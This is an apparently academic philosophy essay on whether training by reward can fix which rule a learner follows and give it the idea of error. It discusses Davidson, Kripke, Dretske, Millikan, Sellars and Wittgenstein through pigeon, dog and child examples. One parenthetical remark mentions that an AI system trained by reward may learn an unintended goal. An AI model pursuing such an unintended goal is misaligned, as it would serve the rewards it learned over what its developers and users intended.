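This objection to the bare triangle is right, but Davidson could accept most of it, since he never claimed that the triangle was sufficient. The objection is a bigger problem for his case against reward. He said that training gives a learner only dispositions. But speakers too are disposed to say certain things in certain conditions, so if no set of dispositions could amount to understanding, it is hard to see how learning to talk would help. If a rich enough set could amount to understanding, perhaps reward could produce that set.

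Davidson's other remarks suggest that he would choose the second option. He describes a speaker's dispositions as "real features of brains and muscles", and he doesn't doubt that someone could in principle build a thinking machine. His complaint about reward is then best understood as being about how little a trained response amounts to. This weaker complaint leaves open what a great deal of training might do.

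### Too many causes

The other job, picking out what a thought is about, is difficult because two people's responses can have many causes in common. Ludwig imagines two people who make the same exclamation while watching the television news. The screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event all cause both exclamations. If we choose the nearest common cause, the two people are exclaiming about the light just in front of the screen. The same problem arises when two people see a cow, because whatever brought cows into existence is also a common cause of what they say.

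In practice we choose the cow because cows are what we notice. Davidson says this too, but Ludwig replies that this explanation relies on facts about our own minds, when Davidson had hoped to use only facts about causes and behaviour that anyone could observe. A creature that could sense magnetic fields might notice quite different things.

In *Triangulating Triangulation*, James complains that critics overlook how much Davidson relies on inborn standards of similarity. Because of these standards, teacher and child find the same objects alike and each other's reactions alike, so they converge on tables without working out which cause is relevant. This explains why they converge, but a child alone would have the same standards and would presumably still respond to tables. In his 2016 paper, James replies that whatever seems similar to a solitary creature is similar for that creature, so it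 can't get anything wrong. This brings back the question of error and Briscoe's doubt about whether the presence of others helps.

Claudine Verheggen gives the most developed defence in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Robert Myers, and a shorter one in *Donald Davidson* (2019). She points out that distance is only half of the difficulty. Even if someone who says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past is responding to something out in the field, it could be the rabbit, its fur, its speed or its loveliness. She concedes that two creatures without language are no better placed than one. Her reason, as Ludwig explains in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (2020), is that a solitary creature can look at a table, turn away and look again, and so triangulate with itself.

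On her account, the speakers themselves have to settle what they are responding to. They disagree about things in front of them, resolve at least some of these disagreements, and in the process learn that what seems to be so may not be so. They acquire definite meanings and the idea of error together, so the fact that the bare triangle provides neither is no objection to her account.

This is probably the best version of Davidson's view, and it shows that reward doesn't supply reasons for a belief. Two people who disagree about whether an animal is a cow can point to its udder, or to the lack of one, as evidence. A trainer can make one answer more common by rewarding it with a biscuit, but the biscuit isn't a reason to think the answer is true.

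Ludwig still has doubts about the argument's starting assumption, that something we can specify independently must determine what a thought is about. As he reconstructs it, Davidson's defence of this assumption is that meaning is public by its nature and that thought is inseparable from language. But triangulation was part of the argument for the second claim, so Davidson can't take that claim for granted here.

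### One walker, two viewpoints

Ludwig also thinks that a solitary creature could find a use for the idea of error. Suppose someone thinks she sees a man on a hillside and walks towards him. Two minutes later she sees only a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees and that the two can't have been in the same place, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. If she has the concept of belief, she can conclude that her earlier belief was false. Briscoe likewise says that people can look back on their own beliefs and distinguish what they took to be so from what was so. Even Davidson's original comparison seems to support them, because the person in it measures the distance to a tree by walking there alone.

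Davidson answers that nobody can have an expectation without already having the idea of objective truth. This answer relies on the premise that Burge's objection put in doubt. A defender could do better by borrowing from Verheggen and arguing that, until something has settled what a solitary creature's states are about, we can't say that it ever took the tree for a man. Perhaps it has one state for dark upright shapes in the distance and another for withered trees close by, and both occurred exactly when they should have. Ludwig's walker already has beliefs about men and trees, and the example doesn't show how a creature with only reactions could acquire such beliefs.

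That is a fair reply, but the lion example doesn't show how a pair of creatures could acquire beliefs either. If we can assume that the walker already has beliefs, she has plenty of chances to notice that some of them were false. So Davidson hasn't established that a creature can get the idea of error only by interacting with others, though human beings may well get it that way.

Even if a learner needed other people to acquire the concept of error, it might not need them to have it. Ludwig argues that we judge which concepts somebody has by what she can do, whatever her history. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, similarly concludes that Davidson's reasons show, at best, that a thinker must be able to triangulate. Davidson appears to have wanted more. He imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical copy of himself that lightning produces by accident in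 a swamp, and denied that it had any language, although anyone could have interpreted its speech. If Ludwig and Montminy are right, a learner with the relevant abilities would have the concept of error even if it had acquired those abilities entirely through reward.

### An explanation or a list of conditions?

Davidson admits that he can't say how a creature gets from the triangle to the idea of error, because we lack words for the stages in between. He writes in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997) that physics could in principle describe every stage, but that we have no way of matching the physical descriptions to mental ones.

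Bringing in language doesn't remove the difficulty. Briscoe argues that to tell somebody something is to intend that you both become aware of what you mean, which already requires thoughts about thoughts. Communication therefore can't be what first makes thought possible. Davidson can reply that neither has to come first, just as trade began even though buying and selling each require the other. This answers the charge that the account is incoherent, but it doesn't explain how talking and thinking began together.

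James defends accounts of this kind. In his view, the bare triangle is a necessary condition that we can state without mentioning thoughts, and we learn something about belief, truth and error by seeing how they depend on one another, even if we can't define them in simpler terms. That seems right as an account of what it is to have the idea of error. But it gives only a list of conditions for how a learner comes to have that idea: other creatures like herself, objects they all respond to, communication, and sentences that bear on one another. The list leaves out what would complete the process, so it doesn't show that reward couldn't do so for a child who already lives among people who talk to her.

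Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, suggests a more modest reading, on which Davidson claims only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. His conclusion about the dog would then be about our evidence. This reading is hard to reconcile with Davidson's statement in "The Emergence of Thought" that dogs "do not have beliefs".

Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Demystifying Davidson*, quote John McDowell's remark that Davidson's position "smacks of magic", and try to remove the magic. They think his arguments show that mastering a language is enough for having a view of the world that can be true or false, but don't show that it is necessary. They also reject the assumption that every state of mind must have content that could be true or false. They say that Malcolm's dog, barking up the oak after the cat has escaped, is directed at the cat and the tree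 without representing them as being any particular way. States of this kind could fill the gap that Davidson had no words for.

Hutto and Satne would also require less of the learner than Davidson, who thinks she must have the concepts of belief and objective truth. They suggest that it may be enough for her to have adjusted to the norms of communicating with other people, which a small child could plausibly do. But a dog that stays off the sofa has also adjusted to something, so they would need to explain why the child has adjusted to a norm and the dog only to scolding.

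## Can a history of rewards settle which standard was taught?

An owner uses scoldings and biscuits to teach a dog to keep off the sofa. The same training would also fit a rule against all soft furniture, or a rule against the sofa only when somebody is in the room, so it is hard to tell from the training alone which rule the dog has adjusted to. If the dog now curls up in an armchair, it has broken the rule about soft furniture but kept the rule about the sofa. Something has to determine whether this was a mistake before we can ask whether the dog knows it was one.

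### A thousand ways to go on

A trainer gives a pigeon grain for pecking at a card with a V on it, and nothing for pecking at a W. After a few hundred trials, it pecks only at the V. The trainer then draws ten new cards, among them a wide V, an L and an M. A rule for pecking must include or exclude each new card, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them. All 1,024 fit the record of rewards, which covers only the original V and W. Adding one of the new cards to the training cuts the number to 512, but drawing another shape doubles it again, and there is no limit to how many shapes the trainer could draw.

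Most of these sortings are arbitrary lists that nobody would think of teaching, but a few follow much more natural rules. The pigeon might have learned to peck at V-shaped figures, at figures with fewer strokes than a W, or at whatever the trainer rewards.

| Card | "V-shaped" | "Fewer strokes than a W" | "Whatever the trainer rewards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (in training) | Peck | Peck | Peck |
| W (in training) | Don't peck | Don't peck | Don't peck |
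| Wide V | Peck | Peck | Depends on the trainer |
| L | Don't peck | Peck | Depends on the trainer |
| M | Don't peck | Don't peck | Depends on the trainer |

Training with the L would separate "V-shaped" from "fewer strokes". But no pattern of rewards could ever count against "whatever the trainer rewards", because that rule just repeats the record. Suppose the trainer absent-mindedly gives grain for a W. A pigeon that had learned to peck at Vs has made a mistake and got away with it, while a pigeon that had learned to peck at whatever pays has done exactly as it should. (Developers who train AI systems by reward have the same worry, that a system may learn a goal nobody intended.)

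The pigeon will either peck or not when it sees the L. Its brain is in some definite state, even if the record of rewards leaves open which standard was taught. So perhaps it learned whichever sorting it would now produce.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that a history of rewards cannot settle which standard was taught. Kripke drew it from Wittgenstein, who often discussed how adults train a child to continue a series of numbers.

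Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both functions. Remembering a general instruction for adding won't help her, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. The sceptic even allows her a perfect memory of everything she did and thought, so the puzzle is what makes it true that she meant plus, not how anybody could find out.

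Kripke raised three objections to the obvious answer, that Jones is disposed to give sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) covers the debate over them.

Jones's dispositions are finite. She would die before she finished reading some very long numbers, so she isn't disposed to give their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, which it will never reach, and that Jones's disposition might extend in the same way. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without being changed, whereas Jones would need a brain perhaps the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't make her a potential world champion now.

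People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith never carries, so he gives 28 for 19 + 19. If he means whatever he is disposed to answer, then 28 is correct, and so is every other answer he is disposed to give. Jared Warren would count only the answers people give when they are sober, rested and clear-headed, and only if answers other than the sum become vanishingly rare as the number of questions grows. But someone who meant a different function and reliably miscalculated it could have the same dispositions as someone who meant addition. The only obvious way to exclude her is to require that she mean addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

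Finally, even a faultless set of dispositions would determine only what Jones *will* say. If she means addition, she *should* say 125, and this is still true when she is tired and says 115.

The point about enormous numbers doesn't apply to the pigeon, but the point about mistakes does. In dim light it may reliably peck at a W. If it learned whatever it is disposed to do, then it learned to peck at Vs in any light and at Ws in dim light, and it does this without error. Including dispositions to respond to correction doesn't help either. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, notes that people adding long columns of figures often "correct" a right answer into a wrong one and sometimes accept bad corrections from others.

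The philosopher David Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke was right. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding would mean doing something different, so quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and less eligible as a meaning. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both the properties of physical things and mathematical functions. Even if Lewis is right, his principle rules out only the arbitrary lists among the 1,024 sortings. It doesn't settle whether the standard was "V-shaped" or "fewer strokes than a W", since neither is the other with an exception added.

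### Being out of step and being wrong

Kripke suggested that the teacher's answers might supply the standard that the learner's dispositions can't. Davidson replied with the sunflower example and with a question from the philosopher Warren Goldfarb. If we can't tell whether a speaker is going on in the same way as before, how can we tell whether she is going on in the same way as somebody else?

We also can't tell from a disagreement whether a learner has misapplied one concept or correctly applied another, as with the learner who called a bull a cow. When the pigeon pecks at the L and gets no grain, it may have mistaken the L for a V, or it may have been right about the number of strokes.

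Millikan makes a related distinction with chess. Someone who has the rules wrong has misunderstood the game, and someone who uses the pieces for a game of her own has made no mistake. Losing is different from both, since a player who knows the rules can still lose. Saying something false is like losing, because a speaker can use her words exactly as her community does and still be wrong about whether there is a cow in the field. To teach a standard in this sense, reward has to create something the learner can fail at, not just someone to disagree with.

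### Giving a brain state a job

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that conditioning could settle which standard was taught without relying on anyone's opinion. He developed the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich explain and criticise it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989).

Dretske begins with indication. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth, because the ring would not be wide otherwise. The same ring may also indicate a wet year. Indication can't be false, since a ring that would have been wide anyway doesn't indicate anything about growth. To represent something, a state must also have the function of indicating it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and an engineer wired it in for that reason, so its function is to indicate the temperature, which it can fail to do.

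Dretske argues that conditioning can give a brain state a function without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state of its brain, which Dretske calls C, occurs when the light is on but doesn't make the rat press before training. Because pressing brings food only when C is present, C gradually comes to cause pressing. C gains this influence because it indicates the light, and a state that occurred independently of the light would not have gained it. Dretske concludes that C now has the function of indicating the light, so if a reflection later triggers C while the light is off, the rat has misrepresented its surroundings.

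Davidson's robot made mistakes only relative to its designer's purpose, but nobody designed C for its job. Dretske's sketch also fits some of the biology. Lockery and Stich compare it with conditioning in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its fleshy spout, or siphon. A shock to the tail strengthens the slug's response to siphon sensory neurons that were active at the time, but not to those that were silent.

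### When is the lesson over?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked an earlier version of the theory, in which Dretske had relied on a learning period. During this period, the teacher makes sure that the learner's new state occurs only with the right things, and this gives the state its content. If the state later occurs with the wrong things, it is in error. Fodor objected that the end of the period is arbitrary, since nothing marks the point after which a pigeon's pecks can count as mistakes.

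He also asked what would have happened if one of the wrong things had appeared during training. If the trainer had shown the pigeon a W in dim light, the pigeon would presumably have pecked. Its state therefore corresponded to "V, or W in dim light" all along, so pecking at a dim W next month would not be a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example in which dogs and blows to the head both cause a certain mental symbol, and we need a reason to say that the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

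The missing end date seems to me the lesser worry, so long as we don't demand more precision than learning has. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with αβ at 0.2, an association reaches about 0.89 of its maximum after ten trials and never reaches the maximum itself. Learning doesn't finish on a particular trial, just as a child doesn't become tall on a particular day. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske no longer needs a date, because C acquires its function when the fact that it indicates the light begins to explain what the rat does. He can also reply that only the actual history counts. No dim W appeared in training, so no dim W helps to explain why the pigeon's state came to control its pecking.

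However, an animal that never stops learning creates a difficulty. A pigeon that pecks at an L and gets nothing has perhaps made a mistake, but it has also had another lesson, which may change the function of its internal state. The dog that stayed with the easygoing friend had such a lesson every time it got on the sofa. If rewards and punishments fix the standard, changing them changes the standard, and after enough evenings at the friend's house the dog is no longer making a mistake when it gets on the sofa there.

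Jesse Prinz, whose theory Artiga (2012) discusses, drew on Dretske's idea of a learning period but focused on the beginning of learning. On his view, a concept can mean only the kind of thing that caused the learner to form it. This avoids the question of when learning ends. But the first V the pigeon saw was also a figure with two strokes, so the view doesn't settle which of the two kinds the pigeon's concept means.

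### Butterflies and a drunken master

Fodor raised this kind of objection to evolutionary theories of content too. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog's ancestors would have eaten equally well whether they snapped at flies or at small dark moving things, so natural selection can't have favoured one over the other. Rewards have the same limitation, because the pigeon earned the same grain whether it pecked by shape or by number of strokes.

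Lockery and Stich show how much this matters with one of Dretske's own cases. Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance. A bird eats several monarchs and afterwards avoids both species. Its state C might represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys.

By Dretske's principle, C represents whatever explains its influence over behaviour. Only the foul-tasting monarchs ever punished the bird, so its C represents monarchs and not viceroys. But suppose the rat's lever delivers food only some of the times the light comes on. By the same reasoning, the rat's C would represent only the flashes that went with food, and the rat would be mistaken about the rest. But surely the rat has learned about the light. If we say instead that C represents everything the animal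 can't tell apart from the cases that trained it, the bird's C also represents viceroys, and the bird never misrepresents anything.

Dretske can answer the first half of this dilemma. Rescorla's experiments suggest that animals learn how far one event changes the chance of another, and the light raises the chance of food whether or not food follows a particular flash. So the light as such helps to explain the pressing. Being a monarch likewise raises the chance of a foul taste, but so does looking like a monarch, at least where viceroys are rare, and nothing in Dretske's principle favours one explanation over the other.

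Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, imagines a species of bird that lives across a whole state, with no viceroys at one end and plenty at the other. Where viceroys are common, C doesn't indicate monarchs, because it often occurs without one. Stich sees no principled way to say how common viceroys must be before C stops indicating monarchs. A bird in the middle of the state that avoids a stray viceroy may have mistaken it for a monarch, or may have correctly classed it as "monarch or viceroy".

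Stich's other example is closer to the dog on the sofa. Fido's master, Clyde, is kind when sober and beats him when drunk. When Clyde is drunk he fumbles with the door lock, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the sound. The state this sound produces in Fido indicates the sound, but also that Clyde is drunk, that he is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. One winter night Clyde comes home sober but fumbles with the lock because his fingers are numb, and Fido hides. Fido's state performed its function if that function was to indicate the sound, but failed if it was to indicate that Clyde was drunk. Stich says his intuitions about functions don't settle which function it had, and I can't find anything in Fido's history of beatings that would settle it either.

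### What past success depended on

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan has a richer account of functions. *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (Millikan, 1991) describes the central problem as that a state can fail to be a true representation either by being false or by not being a representation at all. A theory that mentions only a thinker's current dispositions, and how its states match the world when they are true, can't distinguish these two failures. Millikan therefore looks to history. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but their purpose is to pump blood because that is what led hearts to multiply.

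Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and chases females that fly past. It turns to intercept a female rather than flying straight at her, and the angle of the turn depends on the position and speed of her image on its retina. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees a second, the rule is to subtract a tenth of the speed from the angle, leaving 50, and then subtract 180, which gives a turn of 130 degrees the other way.

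Suppose that no female has ever crossed a male hoverfly's view in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. Then a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the original rule except that the male does nothing at those speeds, fits every successful chase in history. Millikan denies that this is the male's rule, because the exception does nothing to explain why the chases succeeded. She compares this to her coat, which is red and fur-lined but keeps her warm only because it is fur-lined. Even if a blind spot made every normal male do nothing at those speeds, she would say that his purpose was still to follow the original rule and that he was bad at it.

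Such purposes cover cases that no fly has met, and a fly still has them even when it is disposed to do the wrong thing, so Millikan can answer Kripke's first two objections. She answers the third by saying that what one should do is what one has as a purpose. Some will find this too weak, since a heart "should" pump blood only in the sense that pumping is what hearts are for.

She admits to assuming that the exception really is an addition to the rule, which requires an objective difference between natural and artificial properties. Lewis made much the same assumption, and hers has the same limit, because "fewer strokes than a W" isn't "V-shaped" with an idle exception attached.

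On this account, learned purposes derive from inherited ones. A rat that falls ill after a meal will later avoid anything with the same taste. If the meal was soap, the rat acquires the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat ever ate soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. A circus poodle similarly acquires the purpose of riding a bicycle. But Millikan describes the poodle's more distant aim as getting its dinner, and the pigeon's would be getting grain. If the trainer starts rewarding Ws instead, a pigeon that keeps pecking at Vs is fulfilling a learned purpose that no longer serves the aim of getting grain. The more distant purpose seems to be doing whatever the trainer rewards, which is awkward for the account.

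Millikan has a reply to Fodor for cases where the competing descriptions sometimes fitted different things in the past. Male hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds as well as females, so "dart after anything that takes up half a degree of your retina" describes their behaviour better than "if you see a female, catch it". But males left descendants only when they caught females, so catching females is the purpose. The reply is less effective where the descriptions always fitted the same things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises this problem for dragonfly neurons that fire when a mosquito appears, because a mosquito is always both food and a small moving speck.

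One could ask what would have happened if one description had applied without the other, and *Meaning and Normativity*, a study of Millikan's theory, concludes that she needs such facts to deal with some of the cases. In the pigeon's case, the trainer would have given no grain for pecking at an L, so the grain was for the shape and not for the number of strokes. This settles which standard the trainer taught, but only because the trainer already had one and would have applied it to the L. It doesn't settle which standard the pigeon learned. If the pigeon's brain responds to the number of strokes, that response is how it earned its grain, and we can still describe its peck at the L as either a misjudged shape or a correct count.

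### Mistakes that the animal doesn't notice

These problems may have a solution. If they do, it is a fact about the octopus, and not only our opinion, that it misapplied what it had learned when it chose the V. That would count against Davidson's view that a creature without the idea of error is neither right nor wrong about anything.

Even if a history of rewards settled which standard the octopus was taught, it would not give the octopus the idea of a mistake. For both Dretske and Millikan, a hoverfly that chases a pebble has failed at something, whether or not it is aware of failing. Millikan has a good reason for not requiring awareness. If following a rule always required representing the rule, the follower would need a second rule for interpreting that representation, then a third, and so on. So there must be some purposes that nobody represents. She thinks people's explicit intentions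 rest on such purposes, but she leaves it to psychologists to explain how ordinary training in arithmetic gets somebody to mean addition by "plus".

Reward might train recognition too. On Dretske's account, a brain state could acquire the function of indicating that another state is in error. Suppose the trainer adds a key that releases a little grain if the pigeon presses it after pecking at the wrong card, before it has seen whether the card will bring grain. If the pigeon learns to use the key, some state of its brain has come to control the pressing because of what that state indicates. The state might indicate that the pigeon misjudged the card, or only that the card will bring no grain. Those two things have gone together on every trial, so we can't tell from the rewards whether the pigeon thinks it was wrong or just expects no grain.

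## How can understanding grow out of training, if children start with training?

A child's first lessons look much like the pigeon's. Somebody shows her things, makes a sound, and smiles or frowns at what she does next. Nobody can give her reasons yet, because she has no concepts to follow them with, so it seems her first lessons must be training. If Davidson is right, training by itself doesn't give a learner the idea of being wrong. Yet a few years later the child plainly has that idea, and can say, "I thought it was a cow." Either something besides training contributed, or training can do more than Davidson thought.

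### Slabs and number series

Wittgenstein, on whom both Davidson and Kripke drew, returned to this puzzle throughout *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a tribe whose whole language is a few calls. When a builder calls "Slab!", his assistant brings him one. In section 5 Wittgenstein writes that teaching a child to talk is training, not explanation. The teacher points to a slab and says "slab". Wittgenstein won't call this a definition, because the child can't yet ask what anything is called.

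In section 6 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein considers whether pointing to an object while saying a word produces an understanding of the word. He answers that it helps to, but only together with a particular training, and that the same pointing with a different training would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares this to setting up a brake by connecting a rod to a lever, which works only if the rest of the mechanism is there. On its own, the lever could be anything. So he thinks training can cause a learner to understand, but only when much else is in place, including the building work and the people who do it.

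Scholars disagree about how closely Wittgenstein meant this training to resemble the training of animals. His German word is *Abrichtung*, which German speakers normally use only for animals. Wolfgang Huemer, whom Friesen cites, takes it to mean setting up patterns of stimulus and response without any intellectual activity in the trainee. The Brown Book, which Wittgenstein dictated in English in the 1930s, supports this reading. In it he says that he uses "trained" just as we do when we talk about animals, and that such training works by example, reward and punishment.

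In sections 143 to 155, Wittgenstein follows a pupil who is learning to write the numbers. At first the teacher guides the pupil's hand from 0 to 9. The lesson then depends on whether he goes on by himself. He may write the figures in random order, and then the lesson breaks down. Or he may write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein puts "mistakes" in inverted commas here, and he denies that there is a sharp line between random and systematic ones. Later, when the pupil usually gets 0 to 9 right, the teacher points out that the same figures recur in the tens. At some point he carries on alone and we say that he has mastered the system, though nobody can state how far he must get first.

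Wittgenstein then looks for what happens when somebody understands. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another says, "Now I can go on." Perhaps the second person thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or only felt that it was easy. None of these is the understanding, since a formula could occur to somebody who didn't know how to use it. Circumstances, such as having learned to use formulas before, entitle the second person to say that he can go on. If this is right, understanding is not a single inner event that training has to produce, and no particular lesson must have produced it.

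The pupil in section 185 has passed all his tests up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to go on adding 2, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, and he replies that he thought this was how he was meant to do it. Kripke developed the puzzle about plus and quus from remarks like these. But this pupil has something that nobody has shown the pigeon to have, because he is defending his answer. He has learned a different rule from the one the teacher intended, and he also has the idea that an answer can be right or wrong. The beginner who wrote 1, 0, 3, 2 may have been wrong only by our standards. Wittgenstein doesn't say when a pupil gets from one condition to the other. (Hannah Ginsborg argues that a pupil can sense that a number fits the ones before it without first grasping a rule.)

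In section 208, Wittgenstein comes closest to explaining how understanding grows out of training. Someone who lacks the concept *same* has to learn it from examples and practice. The teacher draws one dot, then two, then three, and gets the pupil to carry on, influencing him by agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. Wittgenstein adds that such a teacher conveys no less than he knows himself, so the teacher isn't keeping back a rule that the examples only hint at.

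Davidson would say that a pupil without the idea of being right can take the teacher's rejection only as an unpleasant event. Wittgenstein could answer that human pupils react to teachers differently from how they react to bad weather, and that they need nothing deeper than this reaction to start learning. This claim about human beings makes training the first step in learning, but not enough by itself. Valeri (2025), in *'Bring Me an Apple!'*, also reads Wittgenstein as holding that learning rests on training but that training alone can't fully account for our practices. Wittgenstein describes pupils at different stages very well, but he doesn't explain how understanding grows out of training. He thought philosophy's job was to describe, so he would not have regarded this as a fault.

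### What other people lend and what the learner brings

Meredith Williams, a Wittgenstein scholar, thinks that other people supply what the beginner lacks. When a one-year-old says "milk", her parents treat the sound as a request and bring the milk. In a passage from *Blind Obedience* (2010), quoted in Bakhurst's *Training, Transformation and Education* (2015), Williams writes that a beginner makes judgements and requests only through "a courtesy extended to the learner" by people who have mastered the practice. Training starts the child off inside the practice, and her words count as judgements and requests before she could make either unaided.

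Williams admits that this training resembles conditioning, but she holds that it differs importantly because it aims to make the child conform to a norm, not just to give her a disposition. Bakhurst replies that this only recognises the problem. The aim is the teacher's, and a dog's owner has one too. Owners are also very courteous in Williams's sense. They treat a whine at the door as a request to go out, and tell visitors that the dog knows it isn't allowed on the sofa. If years of this treatment leave the dog without the idea of a mistake but give that idea to a child in the same house, the child must bring something to the training that the dog doesn't.

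Michael Luntley argues that training leads to understanding only in a learner who already has some capacity for responding to reasons. In *Wittgenstein and the path of learning*, he defends an individualistic reading of Wittgenstein against Williams and others who treat learning as initiation into a community's norms. His fullest account of what the learner brings to training begins with a dilemma he adapts from Fodor.

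To learn the concept *red* from experience, a child has to see red things as alike in the relevant way. But if she can already do that, Fodor says, she already has the concept and is learning only a label for it. Luntley points out in *Training, Training, Training* that replacing experience with activity doesn't help. If she can't yet do the thing that would show a grasp of *red*, she must practise something else, and it is unclear why doing a lot of one thing should enable anyone to do another.

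Luntley answers with an example from archery. A coach tells a beginner to keep her shoulders low. She practises this until she no longer has to think about it, and can then notice what it is like to draw the bow with her back muscles. Once she can concentrate on those muscles, she can draw properly whatever her shoulders are doing. Repetition alone didn't give her the second skill, but it freed her attention to discover it. Luntley calls the first skill a platform. He thinks that attention always reaches a little beyond what a learner has mastered, but only a little, which is why learning is possible and also why it takes so long.

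The pupil learning the numbers fits Luntley's account well. Once he can write 0 to 9 without thinking, he can notice that the same digits recur in the tens, which he could hardly have noticed while he was struggling to form a 4. The account therefore explains part of the change. It also helps with the question of whether reward can cause a suitable learner to acquire a concept, because Luntley can say what makes a learner suitable without mentioning the concept. He thinks the kind of attention he describes doesn't depend on concepts.

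But it is less clear that this attention sets the child apart from the dog. Luntley allows that a hunting animal attends to its prey. He says that human attention is inquisitive, and so goes beyond what is needed to fit behaviour to the surroundings, but he offers no evidence that other animals lack this. Noticing something new is also different from noticing that one was wrong. Luntley remarks that a practised archer knows from the feel of the shot, before the arrow lands, that she has done it wrong. This looks like the sense of error that the dog lacked, one that doesn't wait for the consequences. However, the archer already knew what it was to miss when she came to her first lesson. A learner without that idea might get the same feel for a bad shot but only expect the arrow to land in the grass.

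### The trainer's rule and the trainee's

Williams's idea of courtesy has a precedent in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989). In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars wrote that a child begins by making noises that sound like words, and that we call them words "only by courtesy and anticipation". He also tried to explain, by appeal to reinforcement, how the child moves beyond this stage.

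His account depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. A rule about what one ought to do, such as "keep your promises", applies to someone who can understand it and act on it. A rule about what ought to be the case can apply to things without that ability. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains this with Sellars's examples that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock can't obey a rule, and nobody feels sympathy by deciding to. But a clock that strikes at ten past has still gone wrong, in a way that a falling stone never does.

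If all the rules of language were about what people ought to do, a child would have to understand the rules before she could obey them, and she would already need a language to understand them. Sellars avoids this regress by separating those rules from rules about how things ought to be. A child's first words only have to conform to rules of the latter kind, and her trainers see to that. They reason that trainees ought to behave in a certain way, and that they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. For example, if a dog ought to be off the sofa, its owner ought to say "no" whenever it climbs up. Because the owner obeys the rule about saying "no", the dog comes to conform to the rule about the sofa without having to understand either.

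Sellars calls the result pattern-governed behaviour. The pattern exists because something has reinforced it, and the learner needn't intend it. Natural selection can do the reinforcing, as with the dances bees use to tell each other where food is. A person with a standard in mind can also do it, which produces trained fit, as in the dog on the mat. Levine's *Rethinking Sellars' Naturalism* quotes a passage in which Sellars traces the power of rules over behaviour to the "Law of Effect", the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that creatures repeat what has brought them satisfaction.

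So far the child understands no more than the dog, but her training covers much more. She learns to say "This is red" when she sees red things, and to raise her hand after saying "I will now raise my hand". Between seeing and acting, she learns to go from some sentences to others, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". She also learns to avoid certain combinations, such as "It is raining and it is not raining", and Sellars thinks this matters most.

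Davidson's argument about surprise relies on "there is a coin" and "there is no coin" being incompatible. A pigeon trained to peck one key for cattle and another for udders has no incompatible responses of this kind. Sellars suggests that trainers could teach a child to treat two sentences as incompatible by discouraging her from holding on to both at once. Avoiding a combination isn't yet the same as rejecting half of it as false, since people also avoid wearing two hats. It would start to look like rejection if she took back the earlier sentence when she saw evidence against it, and did the same with sentences nobody had drilled her in. Sellars is entitled to hope for that, because he counts knowing how to go on to new cases as part of the pattern.

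The training then extends to talk about language. The child learns to pick out sentences as she picks out tables, and to say when a sentence is out of place. She can correct other people, then herself, and in the end, Sellars says, she can become her own trainer. She gropes towards talk about things and talk about language at the same time, and comes to grasp them together rather than one after the other.

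Adults still rely on trained patterns. Sellars imagines Jones, who goes straight from "All men are mortal" to "So, no non-mortals are men", and Smith, who works out that he is entitled to say the first sentence and that this entitles him to say the second, and then says it. Only Jones is inferring the second sentence from the first, because Smith is reasoning about what he may say. If every inference had to be like Smith's, he would need a further inference to get from each entitlement to the next. So training is more than the first step, because thinking always depends on transitions that people make without consulting a rule.

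This account explains more of the change than the others do. It covers who does the training, what their standard contributes, and what a child learns that a dog doesn't. It also suggests that the question of whether training is sufficient was about too small a case. No single trained response is a concept, but a very large system of them might be, if the learner's responses also govern one another.

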